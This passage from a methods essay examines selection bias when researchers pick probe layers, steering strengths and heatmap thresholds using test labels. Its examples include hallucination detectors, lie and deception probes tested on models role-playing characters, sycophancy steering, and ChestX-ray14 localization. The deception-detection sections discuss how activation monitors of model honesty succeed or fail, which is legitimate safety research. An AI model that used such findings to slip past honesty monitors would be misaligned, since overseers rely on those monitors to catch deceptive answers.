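A bound of 0.010 is still large compared with some of the differences in the table, where LayerMix leads the oracle layer by 0.002 and the middle layer by 0.013. The results support the main benefit Lee and colleagues claim for averaging five layers, that it matches the oracle, but they are weak evidence that it does better.

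The penalty on the probe's weights mattered more than the choice of layer. On the instruction-tuned versions of the models, strengthening the penalty raised the AUC at the oracle layer from 0.935 to 0.957, twice the gap between the middle and oracle layers in the table. Lee and colleagues identified the best penalty in a sweep over several values, so an auditor should ask which examples they used to score that sweep as well.

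A small selection bias also doesn't mean 0.952 will hold for other kinds of text. The datasets supplied both the factual and the hallucinated answers. When Lee and colleagues applied the direction separating them to answers that a model had written itself, the AUC was 0.477, slightly worse than chance.

### Choosing without the test labels

Cross-validation on the training data is the simplest way to choose a layer without using evaluation labels. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used it to choose one detection layer for each of three behaviours in a 32-layer Llama model. They tested every layer and took the earliest one with the highest cross-validated AUC. Their training examples came in pairs, such as an honest and a deceptive version of the same statement, and they kept each pair in the same fold so that no probe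 was trained on one version and tested on the other.

The procedure chose layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy and layer 20 for high-stakes conversations. None of these choices could inflate the scores on the separate evaluation sets.

Cross-validation works poorly when the new task has very few labels. In *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider a user with only 25 labelled questions from the dataset of interest, called the target. With so few questions, comparing 32 layers would mostly reward luck. They choose the layer on other labelled datasets, called sources:

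1. Divide each source dataset's questions, with 70% for fitting and 30% for validation.
2. At each layer, find the direction from the average activation of hallucinated answers to that of truthful ones, using the fitting questions.
3. Score that direction by AUC on the validation questions.
4. Average the AUCs over the source datasets and choose the layer with the highest average.

In symbols, the chosen layer is the j that maximises

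(1/S) × Σₛ AUCₛ(j)

where S is the number of source datasets and AUCₛ(j) is the validation AUC on dataset s at layer j. They then keep this layer fixed throughout the target experiments, so the target labels have no influence on it.

With 25 target questions, combining detectors from the source datasets with one trained on the target raised the average AUC by 6.8 percentage points over the target detector alone. This gain does not show how good the layer rule is, because both methods used the layer that the rule selected.

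Source-only selection relies on the best layer being similar across datasets. For hallucination, Lee and colleagues found that each model's best layer moved by no more than two positions between datasets. But Bajwa and Poesio found that a single model's best layer moved from 12 to 20 when the behaviour changed. The source datasets should therefore concern the same property as the target. Labels for sycophancy, for example, would be a poor guide to the best layer for deception.

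A researcher can also avoid choosing a layer by averaging across all of them. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at each layer and averaged the scores with equal weights. They tested six models on three datasets, and the average did better than a single layer chosen on the training data in all 18 combinations, by 0.55 to 5.15 percentage points of AUC. The choice of a single layer was often unstable. For one Qwen model on one dataset, five training folds led to five different layers.

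Lee and colleagues found that averaging all layers did slightly worse than using the oracle layer. This is compatible with the HalluTracer result, because the oracle layer is chosen using the evaluation labels, whereas HalluTracer's single layer had to be chosen without them. The two teams also read different parts of the network, so the size of the advantage may not carry over.

Learning a weight for each layer raises the same problem of choosing with too little data. When Guo and colleagues fitted the weights on a sixteenth of the training data, the AUC fell below that of the plain average in every combination, by up to 9.2 points. Regularising the fit prevented most of this loss. For the regularised version, they reported the best held-out AUC over several regularisation strengths, which is an oracle setting, but even with all the training data it gained at most 0.79 points over the plain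 average. This use of an oracle is reasonable because they declared it and it favoured the alternative to their own method.

### Ranking layers by separation

Some researchers rank layers by how far apart the two classes lie. A common statistic is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), the difference between the average scores of the two classes divided by their typical spread:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √((σ₁² + σ₀²) / 2)

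Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average scores of the positive and negative examples, and σ₁ and σ₀ are their standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. In one HalluTracer comparison, the chosen layer had a d′ of 1.389, for which this formula gives an AUC of 0.84. The actual AUC was 0.836.

Guo and colleagues used this statistic, which they call the pooled signal-to-noise ratio, to choose their single layer on the training data. It requires no evaluation labels, only training labels, but it can still overstate the separation if a researcher computes it on the examples used to find the direction. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so some direction will separate even randomly labelled examples if there are few of them.

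However, when Lee and colleagues chose five layers by Cohen's d, a closely related statistic, the average AUC was 0.943, barely above the middle layer's 0.941. The chosen layers were scattered across the network, whereas cross-validation usually picked neighbouring layers.

Aiersilan computed another statistic related to d′, which divides the distance between the class averages by the spread within the classes without first projecting onto one direction. In six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, this ratio was highest at the input embedding, before the first layer. The two classes overlapped heavily there, and Aiersilan attributes the high ratio to differences in the words themselves. Cross-validating a probe at every layer takes only seconds, so there is little reason to rely on a separation statistic alone when the goal is detection.

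### When validation picks layer 4

A selection rule that doesn't use evaluation labels can still choose a bad layer if the validation data are too easy. This happened in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, where von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested lie detectors on models playing characters such as a flat-earther. They chose each probe's layer using held-out examples from that probe's training dataset, taking the earliest layer with the highest AUC.

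For most probes, the rule picked a layer near the middle of the network. For two probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, it picked layers 4 and 5 of an 80-layer Llama model. The first was trained on true statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and the second on a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", answered "Yes" or "No".

Von Klinski and colleagues replaced the rule for these two probes by choosing the layer that worked best on a separate collection of role-play scenarios, which gave layers 22 and 36. They report results at both the early and the later layers.

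| Test (AUC) | First probe, layer 4 | First probe, layer 22 | Second probe, layer 5 | Second probe, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false answers under different prompts | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Both answers under the character's prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| False answer made more likely | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| False answer matches the character's belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
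| False answer obeys the instructions | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

At layer 4, the first probe scored close to chance on every test but the first. Moving to layer 22 raised its score on the first test from 0.645 to 0.862. But in that test, true answers always follow an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones follow a character's prompt, so a probe can score well by recognising the prompt. When both answers followed the character's prompt, the probe did slightly worse at layer 22 than at layer 4.

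Layer 22 produced a stronger signal than the earlier layer, but the last row suggests that much of this signal reflected whether an answer followed instructions. In that test, the correct answer to a sum breaks a formatting instruction, for example by using round brackets instead of square ones, and the wrong answer follows it. An AUC of 0.170 means that the probe usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful.

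The rule probably picked an early layer because the training labels were too easy to predict. The first probe's training examples differ only in the instruction before the statement, so an early layer may already separate the held-out examples perfectly. If later layers also separate them perfectly, the rule picks the earliest layer that does.

Bajwa and Poesio nearly had the same problem with training data of this design. Their cross-validated AUC for deception was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. Scores this close to the maximum are almost no help in predicting which layer will work on other data. The best of their five deception probes had an AUC of only 0.706 on role-play scenarios in which the answers themselves were honest or deceptive.

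An audit should count changing the rule as a choice made after seeing a result. Von Klinski and colleagues say that the original rule would have selected "very early layers". If they changed it because of the layer numbers alone, they didn't use evaluation labels, but if they first saw the poor scores on the persona tests, those labels influenced the choice.

The substitute rule also used extra labels, from role-play scenarios that were not part of the final evaluation but resemble it more closely than the probes' own training data do. Only two probes were tuned with these labels, and others might have improved as well. A fairer procedure would have set a rule in advance for when validation scores reach the ceiling, and applied it to every probe.

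Several facts make the change less worrying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had chosen their layers in a similar way, so the change restored the original procedure. Von Klinski and colleagues were comparing these probes with a new one of their own, which had AUCs of 0.980 and 0.976 on the two persona tests, so any advantage from the new rule went to the competing probes. Moving the second probe to layer 36 also lowered its score on the first test from 0.470 to 0.196, and someone tuning for that score would not have kept the change.

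For an auditor, the design of the researchers' own probe matters more. They added training examples in which the true answer disobeys the instructions, to prevent the errors that the last three tests detect. As they acknowledge, the probe's perfect scores on those tests are therefore unsurprising. The persona tests are better evidence, although they share some of the same features.

### Searching over layer and strength together

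A steering vector v changes a model's activations h at some layer by

h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength. The researcher has to choose the layer whose activations supply v, the layer at which to add it, and α. These choices depend on each other. Activations differ in size between layers, so a strength that has little effect at one layer can reduce the text to gibberish at another. Fixing the strength first and then comparing layers would favour whichever layer happens to suit that strength.

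In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) searched over all three settings to find out which texts produce the best steering vectors. They tested three models on 20 target behaviours, such as mentioning coffee or refusing a request. A second language model judged each answer, which counted as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable. For each kind of source text, they kept the highest success rate in the grid of settings.

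Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt that requested the behaviour succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over answers that already showed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues accurately call the best grid score a source's "steering potential", since it is an oracle score. A user who has to pick one combination before seeing the ratings should expect a lower score.

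Searching a large grid can inflate the result considerably. Suppose a researcher tries ten source layers, ten intervention layers and six strengths on 50 questions, with success rates near 40%. Selecting the best of these 600 combinations can add at most about 25 percentage points of bias, or about 8 if the scores have a correlation of 0.9.

Every source in this study went through the same search, so much of the bias should cancel when the sources are compared. It may not cancel completely, because success rates near zero vary less by chance than rates near 50%. In the invented example with a correlation of 0.9, the limit on the bias is about 7.5 points for a true success rate of 34% and 4.3 points for a true rate of 8%. That difference of about 3 points is still far smaller than the 27.8-point gap between the two sources.

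For a held-out check, the researcher randomly splits the questions into a validation set and a test set, chooses both layers and the steering strength on the validation set, and scores that combination on the test set. The combination must stay the same for every test question. Repeating the procedure over several random splits shows whether one source's advantage persists and how much it depends on the split.

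AxBench applies this principle to the steering strength, choosing it on half the instructions and reporting the score on the other half. The score still includes the gain from having ratings to tune on, but users who can run the judge model can get that gain by rating their own trial answers, which is easier than producing the missing boxes for unlabelled photographs in object localization. The score is therefore a fair estimate of what users can expect if they repeat the search with the same judge.

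Li and colleagues separated selection from testing more strictly. They added their vector at the layer already chosen for detection, so they only had to tune the strength. They measured how far the validation activations extended along the steering direction and tried eight multiples of that distance, from 0 to 40. Including 0 meant they could choose not to steer. They picked the multiple that produced the answers best matching the reference answers on validation questions, then tested it on 500 other questions.

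Steering raised the share of correct answers from 27.2% to 30.0% and lowered hallucinations from 67.8% to 64.6%. Picking the best of eight equally good strengths on the 500 test questions could have added about 0.9 points by chance, a third of the 2.8-point gain, if the strengths' scores had a correlation of 0.9. Selection and the final test also used different automatic scorers, so the gain is less likely to reflect a quirk of one scorer.

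### The best layer for detection may not steer best

Reusing the detection layer for steering saves a search but can be a poor choice. Bajwa and Poesio selected their steering layers separately, on training transcripts. They added a vector to a transcript without the behaviour, asked the model whether the behaviour was present, and measured how far its answer moved towards "Yes". They chose the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect.

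| Behaviour | Detection layer | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For two of the three behaviours, the detection layer came at least nine layers after the steering block. Ranking layers by d′ or AUC would have selected the later layer. High separation shows that a layer contains information about a behaviour, but earlier layers may already have largely determined the answer by that point.

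Bajwa and Poesio made strengths easier to compare by scaling every vector so that a strength of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it. They also reported results for seven strengths from −2 to 2 instead of only the best.

In the full results, a strength that scores well on one measure can do badly on others. At a strength of 1, one sycophancy vector raised the judged sycophancy of the model's answers from about 1 to 9.71 out of 10. But the answers' coherence score was only 2.88, compared with 9.67 at half the strength, and the model's own "Yes" or "No" judgements moved in the wrong direction.

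## Validating when the benchmark has only test labels

Most of the remedies so far need labelled examples outside the test set, and some benchmarks have none. ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs from 30,805 patients. Software extracted its labels for 14 findings, such as a nodule or fluid around the lungs, from the radiologists' reports. Only 880 images have bounding boxes, 984 in total for eight of the findings, and all 880 are in the official test split. A researcher who wants boxes to tune a heatmap threshold has to take them from the test set.

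The researcher then has four options: divide the boxed images before development starts, use nested cross-validation on them, freeze every setting and test on a second dataset, or disclose that the test boxes influenced the choices.

### Dividing the patients before development

In *CLARiTy*, Statheros, Wang and Klein (2025) made a localization validation set from half of the test images that had bounding boxes. CLARiTy is a transformer that learns from image-level labels and produces one heatmap per finding. The split gave 442 images for validation and 438 for testing, with 363 patients in each set and no patient in both.

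Dividing by patient matters because two radiographs of one person share anatomy and often the same disease. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) illustrates the danger with an invented study of 30 people who each contribute 20 recordings. A classifier scores 97.0% when the researcher divides the recordings at random, but 71.0% when the test set contains only people who are not in the training set.

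Statheros and colleagues used the validation half to fit the rule that turns a heatmap into boxes. For each finding, they tried 5 amounts of blurring, 171 pairs of low and high thresholds, 6 settings for how far the box extends from the bright core towards the dimmer surroundings, and 3 scales for a final rescaling, which makes 15,390 configurations. They kept the one with the highest accuracy averaged over five IoU levels, then applied it unchanged to the test half.

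With so many configurations and only 40 to 89 validation boxes per finding, the winning validation scores could be up to 4.4 standard errors too high on average, but the test half was not used to choose the winners. An auditor would still want to check the code's history to confirm that the data was split before development, because no one could detect a later split from the final numbers.

To check how stable the choices were, Statheros and colleagues refitted the box rule 500 times on resampled validation boxes and 200 times on random halves of them. Most refits chose different settings, but mean test accuracy changed by at most 0.016 with resampling and 0.020 with halves, so many configurations evidently work about equally well. Single refits varied more, with the middle 95% spanning up to 0.061. The check covers only the box rule. The team had also used the validation half to choose the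 training-loss weights, the checkpoint and the number of layers whose attention maps the model averages, and they did not repeat those choices.

Halving the labels makes the test scores noisier. Only 39 nodules remain in the test half, and the version of CLARiTy for images 224 pixels wide found six of them (15%) at an IoU of 0.5. The standard error of that rate is about six percentage points.

Dividing the labeled images also doesn't remove the gain from having labels to tune on. At an IoU of 0.5, CLARiTy averaged 30.3% over the eight findings, compared with a published 20.1% for ThoraX-PriorNet, the strongest rival at the same image size. ThoraX-PriorNet used a fixed box threshold and was scored on all 880 images. When Statheros and colleagues applied an older fixed-threshold rule to CLARiTy's heatmaps and allowed one box per finding, accuracy was 14.4%, compared with 26.1% for the fitted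 rule. The rules also differ in design, so fitting may not explain the whole difference, but some of CLARiTy's lead probably comes from having boxes to tune on.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation lets every labelled image count towards the score without scoring any image under settings it helped to choose. Baygin and colleagues describe the procedure, which for five folds runs as follows:

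1. Divide the patients into five outer folds, keeping all images of a patient together.
2. Set one outer fold aside and divide the remaining patients into inner folds.
3. For each candidate setting, fit the method on all the inner folds but one and score it on the one left out. Rotate through the inner folds and average the scores.
4. Take the setting with the best average, refit the method on everything outside the outer fold, and score it once on the outer fold.
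5. Repeat the whole choice from the beginning for each of the other outer folds.
6. Pool the results from the outer folds and report those. The inner scores serve only for choosing.

For boxes, the reported score is

(1/N) × Σₒ Σᵢ c(i, θₒ)

where N is the number of boxes, θₒ is the setting chosen without outer fold o, and c(i, θₒ) is 1 if the method gets box i in that fold right with this setting and 0 if it doesn't. On ChestX-ray14, each choice would draw on about 704 images and the score on all 880, whereas a single division gives about 440 for each.

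According to *RobustModelMaker* (2026), the score can be trusted only if every decision uses only the training part of each fold. For a probe on SAE latents, that includes ranking the latents. The number of models to fit grows quickly. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 30 candidates, it is 5 × (5 × 30 + 1) = 755.

Retraining in every fold is easy for a probe that trains in seconds. WSOL networks take much longer to train, but they learn from class labels and don't use the boxes, so the researcher can train each of the 30 candidates once and reuse it in every fold. Because no candidate is fitted to the boxes, the inner folds are also unnecessary, and the researcher can pick the candidate that scores best on all the boxes outside the outer fold.

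The chosen setting may differ across the five outer folds, so the outer score describes the whole selection procedure rather than one threshold. To get a setting for use, the researcher repeats the selection on all the labelled images. The outer score remains the estimate of how well that setting will perform.

Error bars from cross-validation can be too narrow because the folds share training data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a classifier with 90 examples and 1,000 features and found that the usual 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time. They call their correction "nested cross-validation" too, but it estimates the interval's width and doesn't choose settings.

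Nesting is unnecessary if the researcher fixed every choice in advance or has a large, unused test set. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that nesting isn't worth the extra computation when the aim is to pick a classifier. It also acknowledges that the ordinary cross-validation score is too optimistic once it has guided the tuning, so its argument doesn't justify reporting that score.

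Nested cross-validation removes selection bias only from choices that the researcher repeats inside the folds, and it leaves the label-dependent gain in place.

### Freezing the settings and changing the dataset

A researcher can also fix the weights, the threshold and the box rule, and then run the method once on another dataset. That dataset's boxes cannot have influenced any of these choices. The result also excludes any gain from tuning on local labels, so it is a fair estimate of how the method would perform at a hospital with no boxes of its own.

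Statheros and colleagues used VinDr-CXR, a collection from hospitals in another country, to measure how much the missing labels could help. With the box settings from ChestX-ray14, the 224-pixel model located 18.9% of findings at an IoU of 0.5. Refitting only those settings on VinDr-CXR's validation boxes raised this to 25.1%. One finding, an enlarged heart, accounted for 4.9 of the 6.3 points gained, as its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 86.4%. For the 512-pixel model, refitting raised accuracy at an IoU of 0.5 but lowered it from 74.9% to 70.7% at 0.1, the loosest level.

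A low score after transfer is hard to interpret because the original score may have been inflated, the new images may be harder, or the new annotators may draw larger boxes. The second dataset also has to be separate from the images and patients used to develop the model. RSNA Pneumonia, which Statheros and colleagues also used, consists of new annotations on images from ChestX-ray14. In a random test set from it, 72.6% of the images would have matched images or patients in the development data, so they tested only on images from the official test split.

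### When the test boxes have already guided the choices

A researcher who has already tuned on the boxes can only disclose it. This doesn't correct the score, but readers will know to treat the score as a best case.

In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) discloses that a method called PACE was tuned on the same 984 bounding boxes used to score it. PACE multiplies a CAM heatmap by a second map of how unusual each part of the radiograph looks. To make the second map, a network trained on radiographs without disease labels compares each patch with the same position in 1,000 other radiographs. Qiu used the boxes to choose this network, the way of combining the maps, the heatmap threshold, and the rule for drawing a box. A researcher can avoid this overlap by holding back half the patients from the start, so the paper goes too far in claiming that any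 method tuned on this benchmark was tuned on its own test set.

Dividing the boxes at this stage does not create a held-out test. Baygin and colleagues give an example with fifty classifiers, each with 86% accuracy. On a test set of 200 cases, the best of the fifty will score 91.2% on average. If the researcher then divides those 200 cases at random into two halves, the winner still averages 91.2% on each half, because it was chosen for its luck on both. On 200 new cases, it would average 86%.

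Repeating the choice on one half of the cases and scoring on the other removes this luck, as long as all fifty classifiers are candidates again. If only the five that did best on the 200 cases are candidates, the researcher has already used the scoring half to select them. Splitting the cases also can't remove the influence of an idea that came from looking at the results.

Qiu ran such a check on PACE, splitting the boxes into halves of 491 and 493 with no patient in both. Qiu compared 17 configurations on the selection half, each differing from the published one in at most one of the four choices, and again selected the published one. On the other half, PACE led CAM by 0.129 and Grad-CAM, CAM's gradient-weighted variant, by 0.086. Four other random splits led to the same choice, with leads over CAM between 0.091 and 0.137.

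So the choice doesn't depend on a few unusual patients. But Qiu chose the candidates after seeing the results on all 984 boxes, and also thought of multiplying the two maps while working with those boxes. Qiu therefore calls the result evidence of stability, not confirmation.

PACE's accuracy was 0.620 on the selection half and 0.652 on the other half, the opposite of what selection bias would produce. This is only weak evidence against selection bias, because two halves of this size differ by about 0.03 through chance alone, which could easily hide an inflation of one or two percentage points.

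### Moving the predicted box

Qiu also tested how much of a localization score depends on finding the right place. Lungs and hearts are in roughly the same position in every chest radiograph, so a box placed without the heatmap can still overlap the annotation. The *position controls* keep the size and shape of the method's predicted box and change only its position. One shifts the box, one puts it in a random place, and one puts it at the centre of the image, like the centre baseline in the re-test by Choe and colleagues. For each finding, the method has to score higher than the best control.

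The table gives results for one type of network, DenseNet-121. A box counts as correct at an IoU of 0.1 or above, and the accuracies are averages over the eight findings.

| | CAM | Grad-CAM | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.484 | 0.533 | 0.598 |
| Best position control | 0.371 | 0.363 | 0.325 |
| Findings on which the method beat its control | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

Boxes the same size as CAM's but in the wrong place still score about three quarters as much as CAM. The last row leaves out the enlarged heart because a fixed box locates it well enough to meet the criterion. Across three types of network and two ways of measuring overlap, CAM and Grad-CAM beat their controls on two to four of the seven remaining findings, and PACE beats its control on four to seven. The margins can't be compared between methods, because a method with smaller boxes also has a weaker control.

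To decide whether a method beat the control on a finding, Qiu counted only the boxes that one got right and the other got wrong. If position made no difference, each of these boxes would be equally likely to favour either one. Grad-CAM located only 13% of the nodules, but in each of three training runs, all of the disagreements (7 to 10 per run) favoured it. The chance of ten disagreements all going the same way is 0.002, so a method with a very low score can still carry information about position.

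Qiu also gave the test to radiologists, because a heatmap's failure would mean little if nobody could pass. ChestX-ray14 has only one annotation per finding, so Qiu used CheXlocalize, which has two independent sets of outlines drawn by specialists. Qiu treated the outlines of three radiologists as predictions and those of two others as the truth, and also swapped the roles. The radiologists beat their position controls on four to seven of the seven or eight findings, depending on the roles, the overlap measure and the box rule. CAM and Grad-CAM beat theirs on two or three.

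The controls can therefore be beaten, but it is less certain how far the heatmaps fall short of radiologists. With the roles swapped, the radiologists won on four of eight findings, only one or two more than the heatmaps. Qiu also used only cases in which both groups had marked the finding, which made the radiologists' task easier.

### Why the strongest control makes a stricter test

Qiu picked the best of the three controls on the same boxes used for the comparison. This is selection bias again, but here it inflates the control's score rather than the method's. If the three controls were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would score 0.85 standard errors too high on average, and the method would have to beat that score.

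This makes the test much stricter. In simulations of the whole procedure, a method with no positional advantage passed 0.10 to 0.12% of the time, compared with 1.9 to 2.1% against a control named in advance. The counts of findings won are therefore minimums. A method that fails may still have some real positional information, especially on a finding with few boxes.

Choosing the strongest baseline after seeing the scores is therefore safe when claiming that a method beats the baselines, but not when claiming that a method is no better than guessing.

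### Comparing boxes of the same size

PACE led CAM by 0.108 across all 984 boxes when both thresholded the heatmap at 50% of its range. At that threshold, CAM's typical box had 5.92 times the area of the annotation, while PACE's had 1.40 times. A box as large as CAM's cannot reach an IoU above 1/5.92, or about 0.17, even if it contains the annotated box entirely.

Qiu therefore raised the thresholds for CAM and Grad-CAM until their boxes were about the same size as PACE's. These accuracies count all boxes together, so they differ slightly from the per-finding averages above.

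| Method and threshold | Box area relative to annotation | Accuracy, IoU 0.1 | Accuracy, IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, 0.50 | 5.92 | 0.527 | 0.141 |
| CAM, 0.75 | 1.45 | 0.586 | 0.059 |
| Grad-CAM, 0.50 | 2.80 | 0.569 | 0.123 |
| Grad-CAM, 0.65 | 1.36 | 0.578 | 0.053 |
| PACE, 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.636 | 0.097 |

At matched box area, PACE's lead over CAM falls from 0.108 to 0.050, so more than half of it came from CAM's oversized boxes. Its lead over Grad-CAM falls only from 0.067 to 0.058. Qiu measured the leads on the two patient halves at the shared threshold, so they also include the advantage from box size.

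At an IoU of 0.5, matching the area has the opposite effect. PACE loses to CAM at the shared threshold but beats it at equal area. Neither comparison is clearly the right one, and Qiu does not choose between them. Matching the area also requires the annotated boxes, so it is another choice made on the test labels.

An apparent gain can disappear when maps are compared at matched area. Qiu built an alternative to PACE's second map by averaging, for each finding, the CAM heatmaps of the training images with that finding. Multiplying CAM by this average seemed to add 0.049 at the shared threshold, but at matched area the difference was −0.014, and its interval included zero.

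PACE's remaining lead depends on how the box is drawn. All the results above use a box around the largest connected patch above the threshold. When Qiu drew it around the patch containing the heatmap's highest point, PACE's accuracy fell from 0.636 to 0.420, while CAM's fell only from 0.527 to 0.522. With one box around all the pixels above the threshold, PACE scored 0.440 and CAM 0.507. PACE's maps break into several patches, so the rule for choosing among them matters far more for PACE than for CAM.

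The transfer to CheXlocalize was the cleanest test because Qiu chose none of PACE's settings after seeing that dataset. On its 2,744 boxes, at an IoU of 0.1, PACE beat Grad-CAM by 0.042 and lost to CAM by 0.056. Box size again explains much of the result. CAM's typical box had 3.56 times the area of the annotation, so it could reach an IoU of 0.28 just by containing it. After Qiu adjusted the thresholds to make box sizes similar, PACE led CAM by 0.013, which was not significant. The adjustment used the new dataset's boxes, so it helps explain the loss but doesn't cancel it, and a hospital using PACE with its published settings would still have got the worse result.

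PACE is also a poor guide to what the classifier relies on. Qiu covered parts of each image, recorded how the classifier's score changed, and correlated those changes with each heatmap. With DenseNet-121, the correlation was 0.22 for CAM, 0.20 for Grad-CAM and 0.15 for PACE. PACE also had the lowest correlation on the other two networks, which makes sense because half of its map comes from a network that the classifier never uses.

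### What a localization score has to state

Qiu concludes that two localization scores on this benchmark are comparable only if the papers state five things:

1. **Which body of results the work belongs to.** Papers that follow the official split report average classification AUCs of 0.745 to 0.828. Another group quotes the same split sizes but reports 0.849 to 0.870, and the two groups do not cite each other. A difference between them is not evidence that one method is better.
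2. **The heatmap threshold.** Changing it moved accuracy at an IoU of 0.1 by 0.236 for CAM and 0.553 for PACE. Qiu prefers comparisons at matched box area to comparisons at the same threshold.
3. **The rule that turns the thresholded heatmap into a box.** Papers almost never give it. It matters little for CAM, but it decides whether PACE wins or loses.
4. **The score of a position control.** This takes one extra pass over the data and shows how much of the accuracy a misplaced box would get anyway.
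5. **Whether the researchers made design choices on the boxes they report.** If they did, they should say so and, where there are enough boxes, repeat the selection on one half of the patients and score it on the other. They should call the result a stability analysis, not a held-out test.
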